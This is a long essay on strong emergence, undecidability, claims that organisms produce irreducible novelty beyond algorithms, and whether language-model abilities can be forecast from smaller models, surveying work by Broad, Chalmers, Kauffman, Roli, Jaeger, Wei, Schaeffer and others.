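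Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, make a similar inference about physics as a whole. They treat a future theory of quantum gravity as a formal system and conclude from the theorems of Gödel, Tarski and Chaitin that no algorithm could capture all of physics. They therefore add a "non-algorithmic" layer to the theory and infer that the universe can't be a simulation. Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that incompleteness limits what we can know about a system without limiting what the system can do. A universe could follow an algorithm without containing a proof of every truth about itself.

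Redden is right about this, and part of the original argument also rests on a mistake about Chaitin's theorem. The theorem limits only proofs that particular strings are complex, but Faizal and colleagues take it to mean that a formal system can't decide any sentence above a certain complexity. If x is a random number with a million digits, the sentence "x = x" is extremely complex, but its proof takes one line.

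### Experience and the mathematical archangel

The philosopher C. D. Broad gave strong emergence a classic formulation in 1925. He held that some properties of a whole don't follow, even in theory, from complete knowledge of how its parts behave alone and in other combinations. Special laws would have to connect the parts to those properties, and we could learn these laws only by observing the whole. Strong emergence doesn't depend on infinite systems or unprovable statements.

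Broad imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical ability who knows the microscopic structure of ammonia. The archangel could work out what ammonia does to the lining of the nose and to the nerves behind it. But he could not predict what it smells like unless someone had told him or he had smelled it. Broad also thought that much of chemistry might be emergent in this way. Within a few years, quantum mechanics began to explain chemical bonds, which undermined his examples from chemistry but left the example of smell unaffected.

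David Chalmers holds that consciousness is the one clear case of strong emergence, meaning that facts about experience don't follow, even in principle, from the physical facts. He argues that we can coherently imagine a physical copy of a person that behaves identically but has no experience. Critics reply that what we can imagine is a poor guide to what is possible. Someone could once have imagined water without H₂O, even though water is H₂O. On this view, experience may be a brain process even if no one can deduce facts about experience from a description of the brain.

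Whoever is right, being unable to derive experience would be different from lacking a shortcut. We can find out when the R pentomino stops growing by running the Game of Life for 1,103 steps. A perfect simulation of a brain would give every nerve impulse and every spoken word, including "that smells of ammonia". But if Chalmers is right, no further step would yield the smell itself, even with a faster computer or an oracle for the halting problem.

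The missing piece might even be a short law linking kinds of brain activity to kinds of experience. Anyone who added it to the model could derive the smell. Experience would then be easy to compress, even though it couldn't be derived from the micro level alone. A long record of coin tosses, by contrast, is hard to compress but not mysterious.

### Does a macro property have any work to do?

Chalmers's claim is about what follows from the physical facts. Strong emergence in the fuller sense also requires new causal powers, and Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument is the best-known objection to these. Suppose that a pain seems to make someone pull a hand away from a stove:

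1. The pain depends on a state of the brain but isn't identical to it.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, so the brain state is enough to move the hand.
3. The movement doesn't have two separate sufficient causes, as a death would if two assassins fired at once.

It follows that the pain does nothing. Some philosophers avoid this conclusion by counting anything that makes a difference to an effect as a cause, so that both the pain and the brain state can qualify. On this view, ordinary macro causes such as Bedau's transit strike are still causes, but they have no power beyond that of their parts. A defender of new causal powers has to reject the second premise and accept that the laws for particles don't fully determine what happens in a brain. An experiment could in principle confirm this by finding neurons that depart from those laws. Carroll and Parola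 saw no reason in current physics to expect such a departure.

Bedau considers strong emergence scientifically irrelevant. He complains that its defenders keep returning to a single example, the neuroscientist Roger Sperry's account of consciousness, which was by then more than thirty years old. He also argues that strongly emergent powers would have to be brute facts, so that "strong emergence starts where scientific explanation ends". But he allows that consciousness might be strongly emergent, since it has still not been explained in terms of its parts.

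One reply is that science already contains brute facts. Nineteenth-century physicists accepted electromagnetic charge as basic when mechanics couldn't account for it, and Chalmers proposes treating the laws that link brains to experience in the same way. The comparison shows that a basic law can be relevant to science, but physicists accepted the laws of electromagnetism because they led to new predictions. A law about experience that left all behaviour unchanged would be much harder to test, because people's reports of their experience would be the same without it.

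The philosopher of chemistry Robin Hendry offers an example from chemistry. Ethanol and dimethyl ether consist of the same atoms, two carbon, six hydrogen and one oxygen, in different arrangements. The full quantum equation for the electrons and nuclei is the same for both, so Hendry argues that it doesn't account for their structures. His example answers the complaint that current science offers none outside the study of consciousness. But a complete model also includes a starting state, which can differ between the two molecules, so the shared equation doesn't establish that their structures can't be derived.

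### What could an observation show?

A string of unpredictable digits, however long, can't prove that the process behind it is incomputable, because some program contains the whole string and prints it. As with the compression tests, the digits could come from chance or from a calculation that is merely hard.

Physicists can sometimes tell chance from hidden calculation. In Bell tests, they measure pairs of entangled particles far apart and find correlations too strong for the particles to have carried predetermined results. This rules out every local deterministic mechanism, however complex, provided that the choice of measurements is independent of the mechanism. A deterministic mechanism with faster-than-light influences remains possible.

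Telling an incomputable process from one that is only hard to compute is more difficult. The most impressive evidence would be a device that seemed to solve the halting problem. Suppose we gave it 10,000 programs and it immediately and correctly identified which ones would eventually stop. An ordinary computer could produce the same answers given only the number of programs that stop, which fits into 14 bits. It would run all 10,000 in parallel until that many had stopped, and the rest would never stop. This might take longer than the age of the universe, so the device would be astonishingly fast, but its answers would still be computable.

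We would also have trouble checking the answers. If the device's output was that a program never stops, running the program could refute that answer but never confirm it. The best evidence for an incomputable process would therefore be indirect, such as a physical theory that implies the process is incomputable and correctly predicts many other things. To be convincing, the theory would still have to imply this when its constants changed slightly, since we can measure them only to a limited number of digits. Xu and colleagues list as an open problem whether any family of materials with an undecidable gap passes this test.

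## Can an intelligent system produce irreducible novelty?

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. She wrote that the engine could not originate anything and could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She thought it could follow a piece of mathematics but could not anticipate mathematical truths.

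Alan Turing replied to Ada Lovelace's objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). If it means that a machine can never surprise us, he thought it was false: "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." He admitted that this was largely because he calculated hastily. But he thought the objection relied on a mistake common among philosophers and mathematicians, that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. He also asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work had not grown from what others had taught them.

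Turing is right about surprise, but "new" can mean at least three things:

- **New to an observer:** someone did not expect it or did not know it. A student who rediscovers an old theorem has found something new in this sense.
- **New in history:** it has never existed before. This can be cheap. A pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, so almost every thorough shuffle produces one that nobody has ever held.
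- **Absent from every prior description:** nobody could have derived it beforehand, even from a complete model. This is irreducible novelty.

Turing replied to Lovelace that machines often surprised him. The results were new to him, but they followed from the program and its inputs. A defender of Lovelace can therefore accept his reply and still claim that only living things produce irreducible novelty.

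### The uses of a screwdriver

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman has argued for something like this since long before current AI models. His argument concerns affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an animal's surroundings allow it to do. For example, a step lets an animal climb, and a stick lets a crow reach food.

*Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) gives the simplest form of the argument. A screwdriver has an indefinite number of uses, and these uses, unlike whole numbers, have no natural order. Therefore no algorithm can list them all or, in general, search for a new one. Kauffman (2014), in *A Holistic, Non-algorithmic View of Cultural Evolution*, calls the number infinite instead of indefinite but reaches the same conclusion.

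Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, return to the term "indefinite" and add examples. A screwdriver can open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish, and its owner can then rent out the spear for 5% of the catch. Nobody in 1265 could have used one to short an electrical circuit. We also can't deduce one use from another. Someone who uses an engine block as a paperweight can't infer that its corners will crack coconuts.

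Old parts also gain new uses as species evolve. Feathers kept animals warm before they were used for flight, and the swim bladder of fish probably began as a lung. Kauffman and Roli conclude that no model based on set theory can describe how the biosphere evolves.

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, apply the argument to AI. They say an algorithm needs an ontology, meaning a stock of objects, properties and operations that someone has defined in advance. A planning program could work out that an engine block will crack a coconut only if it already knew that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. They compare the program to a child with LEGO bricks, who can build an enormous number of things but only by joining the bricks as designed. A child who also has tape and a cutter can do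 things that no list of joints covers. They conclude that some of what organisms do is not computable, and that algorithms will never achieve general intelligence.

The argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance.
2. The uses have no natural order, and we can't deduce one from another.
3. Organisms find new uses.
4. An algorithm can find only what its ontology already contains.

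The third premise is plainly true, and the first is at least plausible. But the first three could all hold even if an algorithm could also find new uses without a list, so the argument depends on the fourth.

### Lists and searches

The lack of a natural order among uses matters less than Kauffman suggests, because a program can order written descriptions of them instead. If it lists all strings of letters by length and then alphabetically, the list will include every use that anyone ever describes in English, along with a vast amount of gibberish. Kauffman and Roli object that the names for future uses don't exist yet. They also mention Jorge Luis Borges's Library of Babel, which holds every possible 410-page book, and where only a reader can tell a meaningful book from a random one. They are right that the list is useless without a way to pick out the real uses, but whether a computable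 process could pick them out doesn't depend on whether uses have a natural order.

A system can discover new things without a complete list of the possibilities. By Gödel's theorem, no program can list all the truths of arithmetic without also listing falsehoods, but a program can keep proving new truths forever. Similarly, a crow discovers a limited number of uses for sticks in its life, and it doesn't need a list of all possible uses to find them. So a process that finds members of a set can be computable even if no program can list the whole set.

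Kauffman and Roli's claims about set theory are weaker still. One axiom of the theory says that two sets are identical if they have the same members. Since nobody can prove whether a screwdriver and an engine block have the same uses, they infer that the axiom fails for affordances, and that numbers, equations and nearly all of mathematics fail with it. But the axiom doesn't require anyone to be able to prove that two sets have the same members. No algorithm can determine in every case whether two programs print the same set of numbers, yet mathematicians reason about those sets all the time.

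That leaves the fourth premise, which depends on what "contains" means. If it means that someone wrote the thing down, the density automata of Crutchfield and colleagues are a counterexample. Nobody had programmed checkerboards or particles into their genetic algorithm, yet it turned a useless checkerboard into a useful one, much as a lung became a swim bladder. Similarly, in Tierra, Tom Ray's simulation of the early 1990s, self-copying programs competed for computer memory, and some evolved to lose part of their copying code and use their neighbours' instead.

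Roli and colleagues answer that in such cases the ontology contained these things implicitly. They discuss Avida, a later simulation in the same tradition, where digital creatures learn to live on "new" nutrients. They say the creatures can do so only because the programmer had made those nutrients a potential food. On this reading the fourth premise is true, because whatever a program does follows from its instructions and inputs. But the laws of physics and the state of the world in 1265 may also implicitly contain every later use of a screwdriver, although they include no term for "screwdriver" or "use". The premise separates organisms from algorithms only if the behaviour of organisms does not follow from a complete model, which is what the argument was meant to prove.

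Roli and colleagues apply a stricter standard to machines than to organisms. They consider an objection like Turing's and reply that surprising moves by a chess program only show the limits of our knowledge or computing power. They say the moves are still deducible, even if the only way to predict them is to run the program. This is correct, but our inability to foresee the uses of a screwdriver might equally reflect our own limits.

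They also describe a robot that has to open a coconut and has only an engine block. It might discover by bumping into the block that the corners are hard and sharp, but it would have no reason to treat this as progress, so success would be "blind luck". This fairly describes a hard search, in which nothing is rewarded until the last step. Natural selection can't look ahead either, but it can still produce something that takes many steps when the intermediate steps happen to be useful for something else. The same can happen in a program.

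### Simulating the crow

Suppose a computer simulated a crow, a stick and a log with a grub in it, particle by particle. The programmer would have to supply the laws of physics, the starting state and a record of any chance events. If the real crow would get the grub out with the stick, so would the simulated one, although the program contains no code about sticks or grubs. Nobody could build such a computer, but irreducible novelty is a claim about what is possible in principle.

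Kauffman and Roli briefly consider a computational model of the whole biosphere and grant that the enormous number of possible outcomes would be only a practical obstacle. There are about 10²⁶⁰ possible proteins that are 200 amino acids long. By their figures, if every particle in the universe had made a different one at each of the shortest meaningful moments since the Big Bang, the particles would have made about 10¹⁴⁰ by now. (Making them all would therefore take 10¹²⁰ times the age of the universe, not 10³⁷ times as the paper states.) Kauffman and Roli rule the model out because they think it would have to specify sets of affordances. But a physical simulation would not have to, just as the rules of the Game of Life don't have to specify gliders.

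They also discuss Pierre-Simon Laplace's imaginary intellect, which knows every force and position in nature and can calculate the entire future. Their first reply is that "we are clearly referring to human impossibility". This concedes most of the case for irreducible novelty, because what people can't foresee may still follow from a complete model. They add that we don't know which functions will turn out to matter, such as an elephant using its trunk to spray itself with water and cool down. This is a problem for a biologist who describes animals in terms of trunks and cooling, but not for Laplace's intellect, which can predict how the particles move without knowing which functions matter.

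Their remaining reply is that selection acts on whole organisms, so the whole explains the parts. But Bedau's glider gun also affects individual cells, and the update rule still determines everything. *Biocosmology* (2022) is more cautious. It calls deterministic laws for the development of biological complexity a pragmatic impossibility "at the very least", and attributes to others the claim that they are impossible in principle. It also counts possible biospheres as arrangements of physical parts, starting with the base pairs of DNA, and a simulation needs nothing more than those parts and their arrangement.

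Someone could still reject the simulation by denying that physics is computable. As Redden points out, this would require physical processes that do more than any Turing machine can, and there is no evidence that such processes exist. The case for irreducible novelty would then depend on physics rather than on the screwdriver example.

### Knowing what matters

In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) borrow a distinction between small worlds, where every problem is well defined, and large worlds, where information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading. Algorithms work in small worlds, but an organism lives in a large one and must work out what is relevant before it can apply any rule. Jaeger and colleagues argue that no algorithm can fully capture this process, because the features that might matter don't form a definite set and have no property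 in common. Narrowing them down by a search also leads to a regress, because that search needs limits too, and finding those limits would take another search.

Organisms don't need a further search to produce every restriction, so the regress can end. A bacterium swims towards sugar because it inherited receptors that respond to sugar, not because it selected sugar from an endless list of features. Bacteria with useless receptors left fewer descendants. A program can also start with a fixed habit of attending to certain things and change the habit when it fails. Jaeger and colleagues themselves describe the process as "in essence, a Darwinian adaptive evolutionary dynamic", and computers run processes of that kind.

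Jaeger and colleagues make a better point when they distinguish simulating a process from claiming that the process is a computation. A simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, and a simulated crow may not want anything. But if a simulation gets every one of the crow's movements right, those movements are derivable, whether or not the crow is a computer. Jaeger and colleagues also note that physical processes are rarely as discrete or deterministic as algorithms. That is a good reason not to call the world a computer, but it applies equally to physical systems that aren't intelligent, such as a kettle.

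The remaining difference is in goals. An organism continually rebuilds itself and can die, so things can be good or bad for it, while a program's purposes come from outside. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) gives this as a reason to expect general intelligence from a biological laboratory sooner than from current AI research. The difference may well be important, but a discovery can be equally new, or equally derivable, no matter whose purposes it serves. Roli and colleagues also take seriously the objection that nobody may be able to tell a sophisticated algorithm from a true agent by observation, and reply mainly that their account explains more. But an algorithm that could pass for an agent would have to find new uses about as well as an agent does, which they say algorithms can't do.

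Published replies to these papers are few and mostly informal. In a LessWrong discussion, *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, one commenter disputes the claim that nothing an algorithm does comes from the history of its own internal organisation, arguing that a language model's trained weights are exactly such a history. The person who started the discussion asks why a system that learns would need a predefined list of uses. Neither point is a developed argument, but both are about real weaknesses.

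A blog review with the same title as Jaeger and colleagues' paper, *Naturalizing relevance realization*, objects that the paper defines computation too narrowly. It suggests that networks of communicating machines could avoid the regress, and concludes that life is "hypercomputational", able to compute what no Turing machine can. *Closing the Loop* (2024) also calls its model of organisms hypercomputational, because the model handles self-reference. Both concede too much to the view that Turing machines can't do what organisms do. A network of ordinary computers can't compute anything that a single one couldn't compute more slowly. Ordinary computers can also handle self-reference. Roli and colleagues cite work that programmed the circular diagram the biologist Robert Rosen used to represent a living system.

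Current AI models are not especially good at improvising with objects. For *CreativityBench*, Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 150,000 affordances for some 4,000 things and built 14,000 tasks from them, such as opening a sealed box with a key. The ten language models they tested often chose a plausible object but missed the part or physical property that made it work. Requiring those details cut performance by more than 60%, and the models did worse on rare uses. Gains from model size soon levelled off, and prompts to reason step by step helped little. Stronger models have come out since, and low scores show only that the models tested are bad at the task, not that no algorithm could do it. The test is also limited in a way that matters for Kauffman's argument, because every task comes from a list of known uses and so can't show whether a model would find one that the list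 lacks.

### Evolution without end

Roli and colleagues think their argument explains why simulated evolution always seems to stall at some level of complexity, while life has kept producing new forms for billions of years. Researchers call a process that keeps producing new forms open-ended, and some have tried to define open-endedness precisely.

Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence*, first define a system as open-ended if, whatever its complexity now, it will later be more complex. A program that just counts upward meets this condition for Kolmogorov complexity, so they also define strong open-ended evolution, in which complexity must keep growing without large drops and the measure must give low values to random strings. One such measure is sophistication. It splits the shortest description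 of a string into a program, which holds the structure, and an input, which holds the accidental details, and counts only the program.

They also define a state of the system as adapted if a program of at most ε bits, for some fixed ε, can derive the environment from it. Their main theorem is that if a system keeps reaching adapted states and these show strong open-ended evolution, no program can compute when the adapted states occur.

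The proof starts by supposing that a program could compute the time of the ith adapted state from i. The program and i together would then describe the time, which determines the state. The program is the same for every i, so when i is a random-looking number, nearly everything in the description besides the program is accidental detail. Infinitely many adapted states would therefore have hardly any more structure than the program, and the structure would not keep growing.

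A stronger corollary is that no program can find more than a limited number of the adapted states. This seems to rule out more than they intended. If the system and its environment are both computable, we can run them side by side and, at every step, try all programs of up to ε bits on the current state. Running these in parallel would eventually reveal every adapted state, so no computable system in a computable environment can meet their standard. Their only example is a version of Chaitin's model of evolution in which each step requires solving the halting problem, and they acknowledge that it is not computable.

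The theorem therefore shows that this kind of endless growth needs an incomputable ingredient. It doesn't show that an ordinary program can produce irreducible novelty, or that life does. The standard may also be too strict for biology. Sophistication, like Kolmogorov complexity, ignores running time, so a structure scores low if a short program can produce it, even if that takes billions of years. *Biological arrow of time* (2024) tries to explain open-ended evolution as a computational process in which higher-order systems simulate lower-order ones and solve problems those systems can't decide. If the lower-order systems can run any program, this too would require an oracle. Gershenson's *Emergence in artificial life* (2022) accepts the link between undecidability and open-ended evolution, but denies that emergence in general requires undecidability.

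Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness for an observer instead. The observer watches a series of products and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the error in predicting product T after seeing the first t products. The series is novel if, however much the observer has seen, something harder to predict always lies further ahead:

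$$\forall t,\ \forall T > t,\ \exists T' > T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

It is learnable if seeing more of the series always makes later products easier to predict:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t < t' < T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

An open-ended system has to be both. Their examples show why neither condition is enough:

| System | Novel? | Learnable? |
|---|---|---|
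| A television showing random noise | No, once the observer has learned the noise's statistics | Yes |
| A television that keeps switching to unrelated kinds of noise | Yes | No |
| Successive strategies of the Go program AlphaGo, for human players | Yes | Yes |

The answer also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse would find the designs new but could not understand them, while a sufficiently advanced alien would understand them but find nothing new. The system would be open-ended only to an observer who finds the designs both new and comprehensible, such as an engineering student.

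By this definition, a system can be both open-ended and completely derivable. Anyone with AlphaGo's code, its random inputs and enough computing time could reproduce every strategy it found. The definition also allows for systems that are open-ended only for a while. AdA, an agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, stops producing much that is new after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited variety of its tasks and the size of its neural network. Limits like these may also explain why simulated evolution stalls, without assuming any limit on what algorithms can do in principle.

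### A new proof from old axioms

Roli and colleagues use mathematics to argue that creativity is more than computation. They cite Andrew Wiles, who compared proving Fermat's last theorem to stumbling around in one dark room after another until he found each light switch. They say that each step into a new room is an insight, and that "the insight itself is not algorithmic".

Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified the proof as correct in *Lean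 verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The proof was new to every observer, including Alpöge, and new in history, since people had looked for one for more than 160 years. But it was not irreducible, because it follows from axioms that mathematicians already accepted, and every definition in it builds on earlier ones. Cariani would presumably call it combinatoric. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, a proof needs hardly any information beyond the axioms and the hypothesis, because a short program could go through all possible texts in order of length, check each one, and stop at the first that proves the hypothesis.

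That program would never finish in practice. Michael Rubinstein, who ran independent checks, reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that his checks also confirmed a shorter, 76,000-line version of the proof. Even if each line had only ten characters, drawn from a hundred possible symbols, there would be 10^1,520,000 texts of that length to search. The achievement was to find a proof without searching them all. Although the result was already implicit in the axioms, it was a large amount of new knowledge for any observer with limited computing time.

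This counts against the claim that mathematical insight can't be algorithmic. Claude runs on digital computers, and a Turing machine could carry out the same calculations if it received the same inputs and random numbers. Whatever insight Claude contributed was therefore the product of an algorithm. A defender of the claim could say that the decisive insights came from Alpöge, who guided the approach, or from the human mathematics in Claude's training data. But Alpöge himself said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof also counts against Lovelace's remark, because people could ask a machine to prove the Riemann hypothesis but nobody knew what steps to order it to perform.

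The proof is a less useful test of Jaeger and colleagues' claim about relevance. Bernhard Riemann had posed the problem, and Lean provides an exact standard of success, so in their terms this was still a small world, though an extremely difficult one. In July 2026, according to Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), Jaeger was still arguing that organisms differ from AI in their ability to judge which problems are relevant. It would be better evidence against him if a machine with no assigned problem came up with a conjecture that mathematicians found worth decades of work.

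The proof also doesn't establish that human mathematicians work algorithmically, since people and machines may reach the same theorem by different routes. Whether a crow's next trick follows from a complete model of the crow and its surroundings depends on whether physics is computable, which a proof about the distribution of prime numbers doesn't address.

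## Which abilities of AI models can be predicted before they appear?

Developers have a complete description of every language model they train. They can store its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the prompt and any random numbers used to select its words. They can then run the calculation again and get the same answer, as long as the chips add the numbers in the same order. Training is also a calculation, and anyone who kept the data, the code and the random seed (the number that sets the starting parameters and the order of the data) could in principle repeat it. Yet new models have often had abilities that their developers did not expect.

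Because a large training run is expensive, developers want a shortcut, a way to predict a large model's abilities from small, cheap models. They have one for the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. The loss falls smoothly as models grow, along a curve called a scaling law. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) note that such curves hold over more than seven orders of magnitude, but their paper is about abilities that don't seem to follow one.

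### The jumps of 2022

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a set of simple arithmetic problems, scores stayed close to zero until OpenAI's GPT-3 models reached 13 billion parameters and Google's LaMDA models reached 68 billion, and then rose sharply. For three-digit addition alone, *Large Language Models and Emergence* cites scores of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

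The Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows how badly a forecast could go wrong. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. Google later trained PaLM, a larger model with the same general design and 540 billion parameters, and it scored above chance, which showed that increasing the size was enough.

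Performance depends on more than size. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while LaMDA and GPT-3 models more than twice as large did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data. Performance also depends on the prompt. Asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step helped only above roughly 100 billion parameters, so anyone who tested large models before this technique existed would have underestimated them.

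The definition combines two claims, that an ability appears suddenly and that nobody could have predicted when. Each can be true without the other.

### Ten tokens in a row

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of the jumps came from the way researchers had scored the answers. Suppose that a model's loss on each token falls smoothly with its number of parameters N:

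$$\text{loss}(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad p(N) = e^{-\text{loss}(N)}$$

Here c is a constant, α is negative, and p is the chance that the model gets a token right. If an answer has L tokens, the model must get all of them right, and the tokens are independent, then

$$\text{accuracy}(N) \approx p(N)^L$$

The table works this out for answers of ten tokens.

| Chance of getting each token right | Whole answers right | Average number of wrong tokens |
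|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.01% | 6 |
| 0.60 | 0.6% | 4 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Per-token accuracy rises by about the same amount from each row to the next, and the number of wrong tokens falls by about two. But nearly all of the gain in fully correct answers comes in the last step. A model in the first row gets about one answer in 9,500 right, so it would almost certainly score zero on a hundred-question test.

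Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether apparent jumps in ability depend on how answers are scored. They had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict score but used many more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92% of the abilities others had labelled emergent appeared under one of two scoring methods. One gives credit only for an exact match. The other, for multiple-choice questions, gives full credit if the model puts the highest probability on the correct option and none otherwise. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

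The formula assumes that tokens are independent, which the paper acknowledges is false, but it still fits the pattern of the published jumps. So the jumps are not evidence that anything sudden happened inside the models. The strict score is still useful, because someone who wants a model to add up invoices needs every digit to be right. For them, a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.80 is useless, and one at 0.99 is nearly good enough. But the strict score was a poor measure to extrapolate. A forecaster could have measured per-token accuracy in small models, extrapolated that, and raised the result to the tenth power to predict the strict score.

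In their original paper, Wei and colleagues found that the loss on six of the emergent tasks was already improving while the scores were still flat, but they could not use it to predict when the scores would rise.

Averages can mislead in a similar way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that combining easy and hard questions can create an apparent threshold when neither group has one. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) describe cases where larger models get better on some questions and temporarily worse on others, so the total score appears flat.

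### Two models of the same size

Some jumps in ability remain even with a smoother score. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used hundreds of random seeds to train small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to add numbers of up to 35 digits. They then tested the networks on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters because some networks had learned a method that works for longer numbers and others hadn't, despite having the same size, data and settings.

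Researchers usually train one model of each size, so they can't see how scores vary among models of the same size. Suppose successful models score 90% and failed ones score zero. If the share of successes rises from 40% to 60% as the models grow, the average score rises from 36% to 54%, but the most common score jumps from 0% to 90%. Zhao and colleagues found that the most common score jumped in this way, while the average score and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

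The two clusters remained under a continuous score, the worst loss on any token of the answer. This counts against the idea that a better metric will always smooth out a jump, and also against the idea that an ability arrives at one particular size. Single-layer networks never managed the longer sums, however wide they were. The first successes appeared abruptly at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer in the experiments that varied width, but most runs succeeded only at larger sizes.

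Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost far too much, so the team took Qwen2.5, a model with half a billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, and retrained it with 80 different seeds. Multiple-choice questions made up 10% of the new training data. Some of the 80 models scored almost nothing on such questions because they never learned to answer in the right format, while the rest did about as well as guessing or better. A model three times as large always learned the format. This is weaker evidence than the addition experiment because the 80 models all came from the same trained model and so are not independent, and because the jump in scores reflects following the format more than knowing the answers.

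The seed is part of the complete model, so each of these outcomes can be derived by running the training. Nobody knows a quicker way to get from the seed to the outcome, but the share of successes changes slowly enough to extrapolate. Likewise, when Rule 30 starts from a random row, the chance that a cell is black is easy to work out, but its actual colour is not.

A jump can also be both real and predictable. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve only if it has a minimum number of layers, and presents this as a strong argument against the "mirage" view. The result does show that a sharp threshold need not come from the metric. But theory provides a shortcut here, because anyone who knows the minimum can predict which networks will fail for lack of layers. They can't predict which of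 the others will succeed, because a network with enough layers may still not learn the method.

### How far the loss can take a forecast

Many forecasts of scores on particular tasks first predict the loss from the amount of computing, and then the score from the loss. The second step is a drastic coarse-graining, since it reduces billions of parameters to a single number, but it works better than one might expect. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same loss have similar abilities even if their sizes and architectures differ, as long as the mix of training data stays the same. However, the relationship between loss and score differs a great deal between tasks. On some tasks it isn't predictable, or the score even gets worse for a while as the loss falls.

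The average loss can also fail to reflect the ability in question. Suppose that one token in a thousand is a digit in a ten-digit sum. If a model's chance of getting each such digit right rises from 0.80 to 0.99, its loss on them falls from 0.22 to 0.01, but its average loss over all text falls by only about 0.0002. That change is too small to notice, yet the model now gets nine sums in ten right instead of one in nine. Two-stage forecasts succeed because many abilities happen to improve together when the data stay the same, but they may not do so when the data mix changes.

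*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) feeds the losses on individual tokens, rather than their average, into a neural network along with the model's earlier scores to predict its later scores. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for a standard curve. That average could still include a miss of 40 points on one task, and a miss like that would be expected on a task where an ability appears suddenly. Earlier scores also help least when they are all close to chance.

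*Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) predicts scores from two macro variables, training compute and the amount of text in the prompt, and reports accurate results for two Llama-2 models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) surveys the field and finds that simple power laws often work in controlled experiments but often fail in practice because metrics are noisy and developers train their models differently.

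The abilities that people can forecast are mostly those that small models already have to a slight degree, measured on a score fine-grained enough to detect them. These forecasts also depend on the larger model being built and trained the same way, but commercial developers keep changing their methods.

### Emergence inside the network

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell count a jump in a score as emergence only if new coarse-grained representations inside the network cause it. They distinguish between systems whose order arises from simple parts and systems that absorb order from a complicated environment. A quartz crystal is the first kind, because it produces a voltage under pressure although nobody designed or trained its atoms to do so. A language model is the second kind. It absorbs a vast amount of human writing, and training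 adjusts every parameter individually, so a new skill may be no more emergent than a feature that a programmer has added. They give the example of a program that does nothing useful until someone writes its last loop, at which point its performance jumps without any emergence.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell count OthelloGPT among their more promising cases. This transformer was trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, yet researchers found a representation of the board inside it. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell still consider the case unproven, because a later study described the representation as a large collection of separate rules of thumb, and because they found only weak evidence that the network uses it to choose moves.

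Berti and colleagues use much the same standard. They look for a simple internal mechanism that tracks the ability, check whether changing it changes the behaviour, and ask whether someone who knows the mechanism can ignore the individual parameters. By their account, no one has run such a test on most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued.

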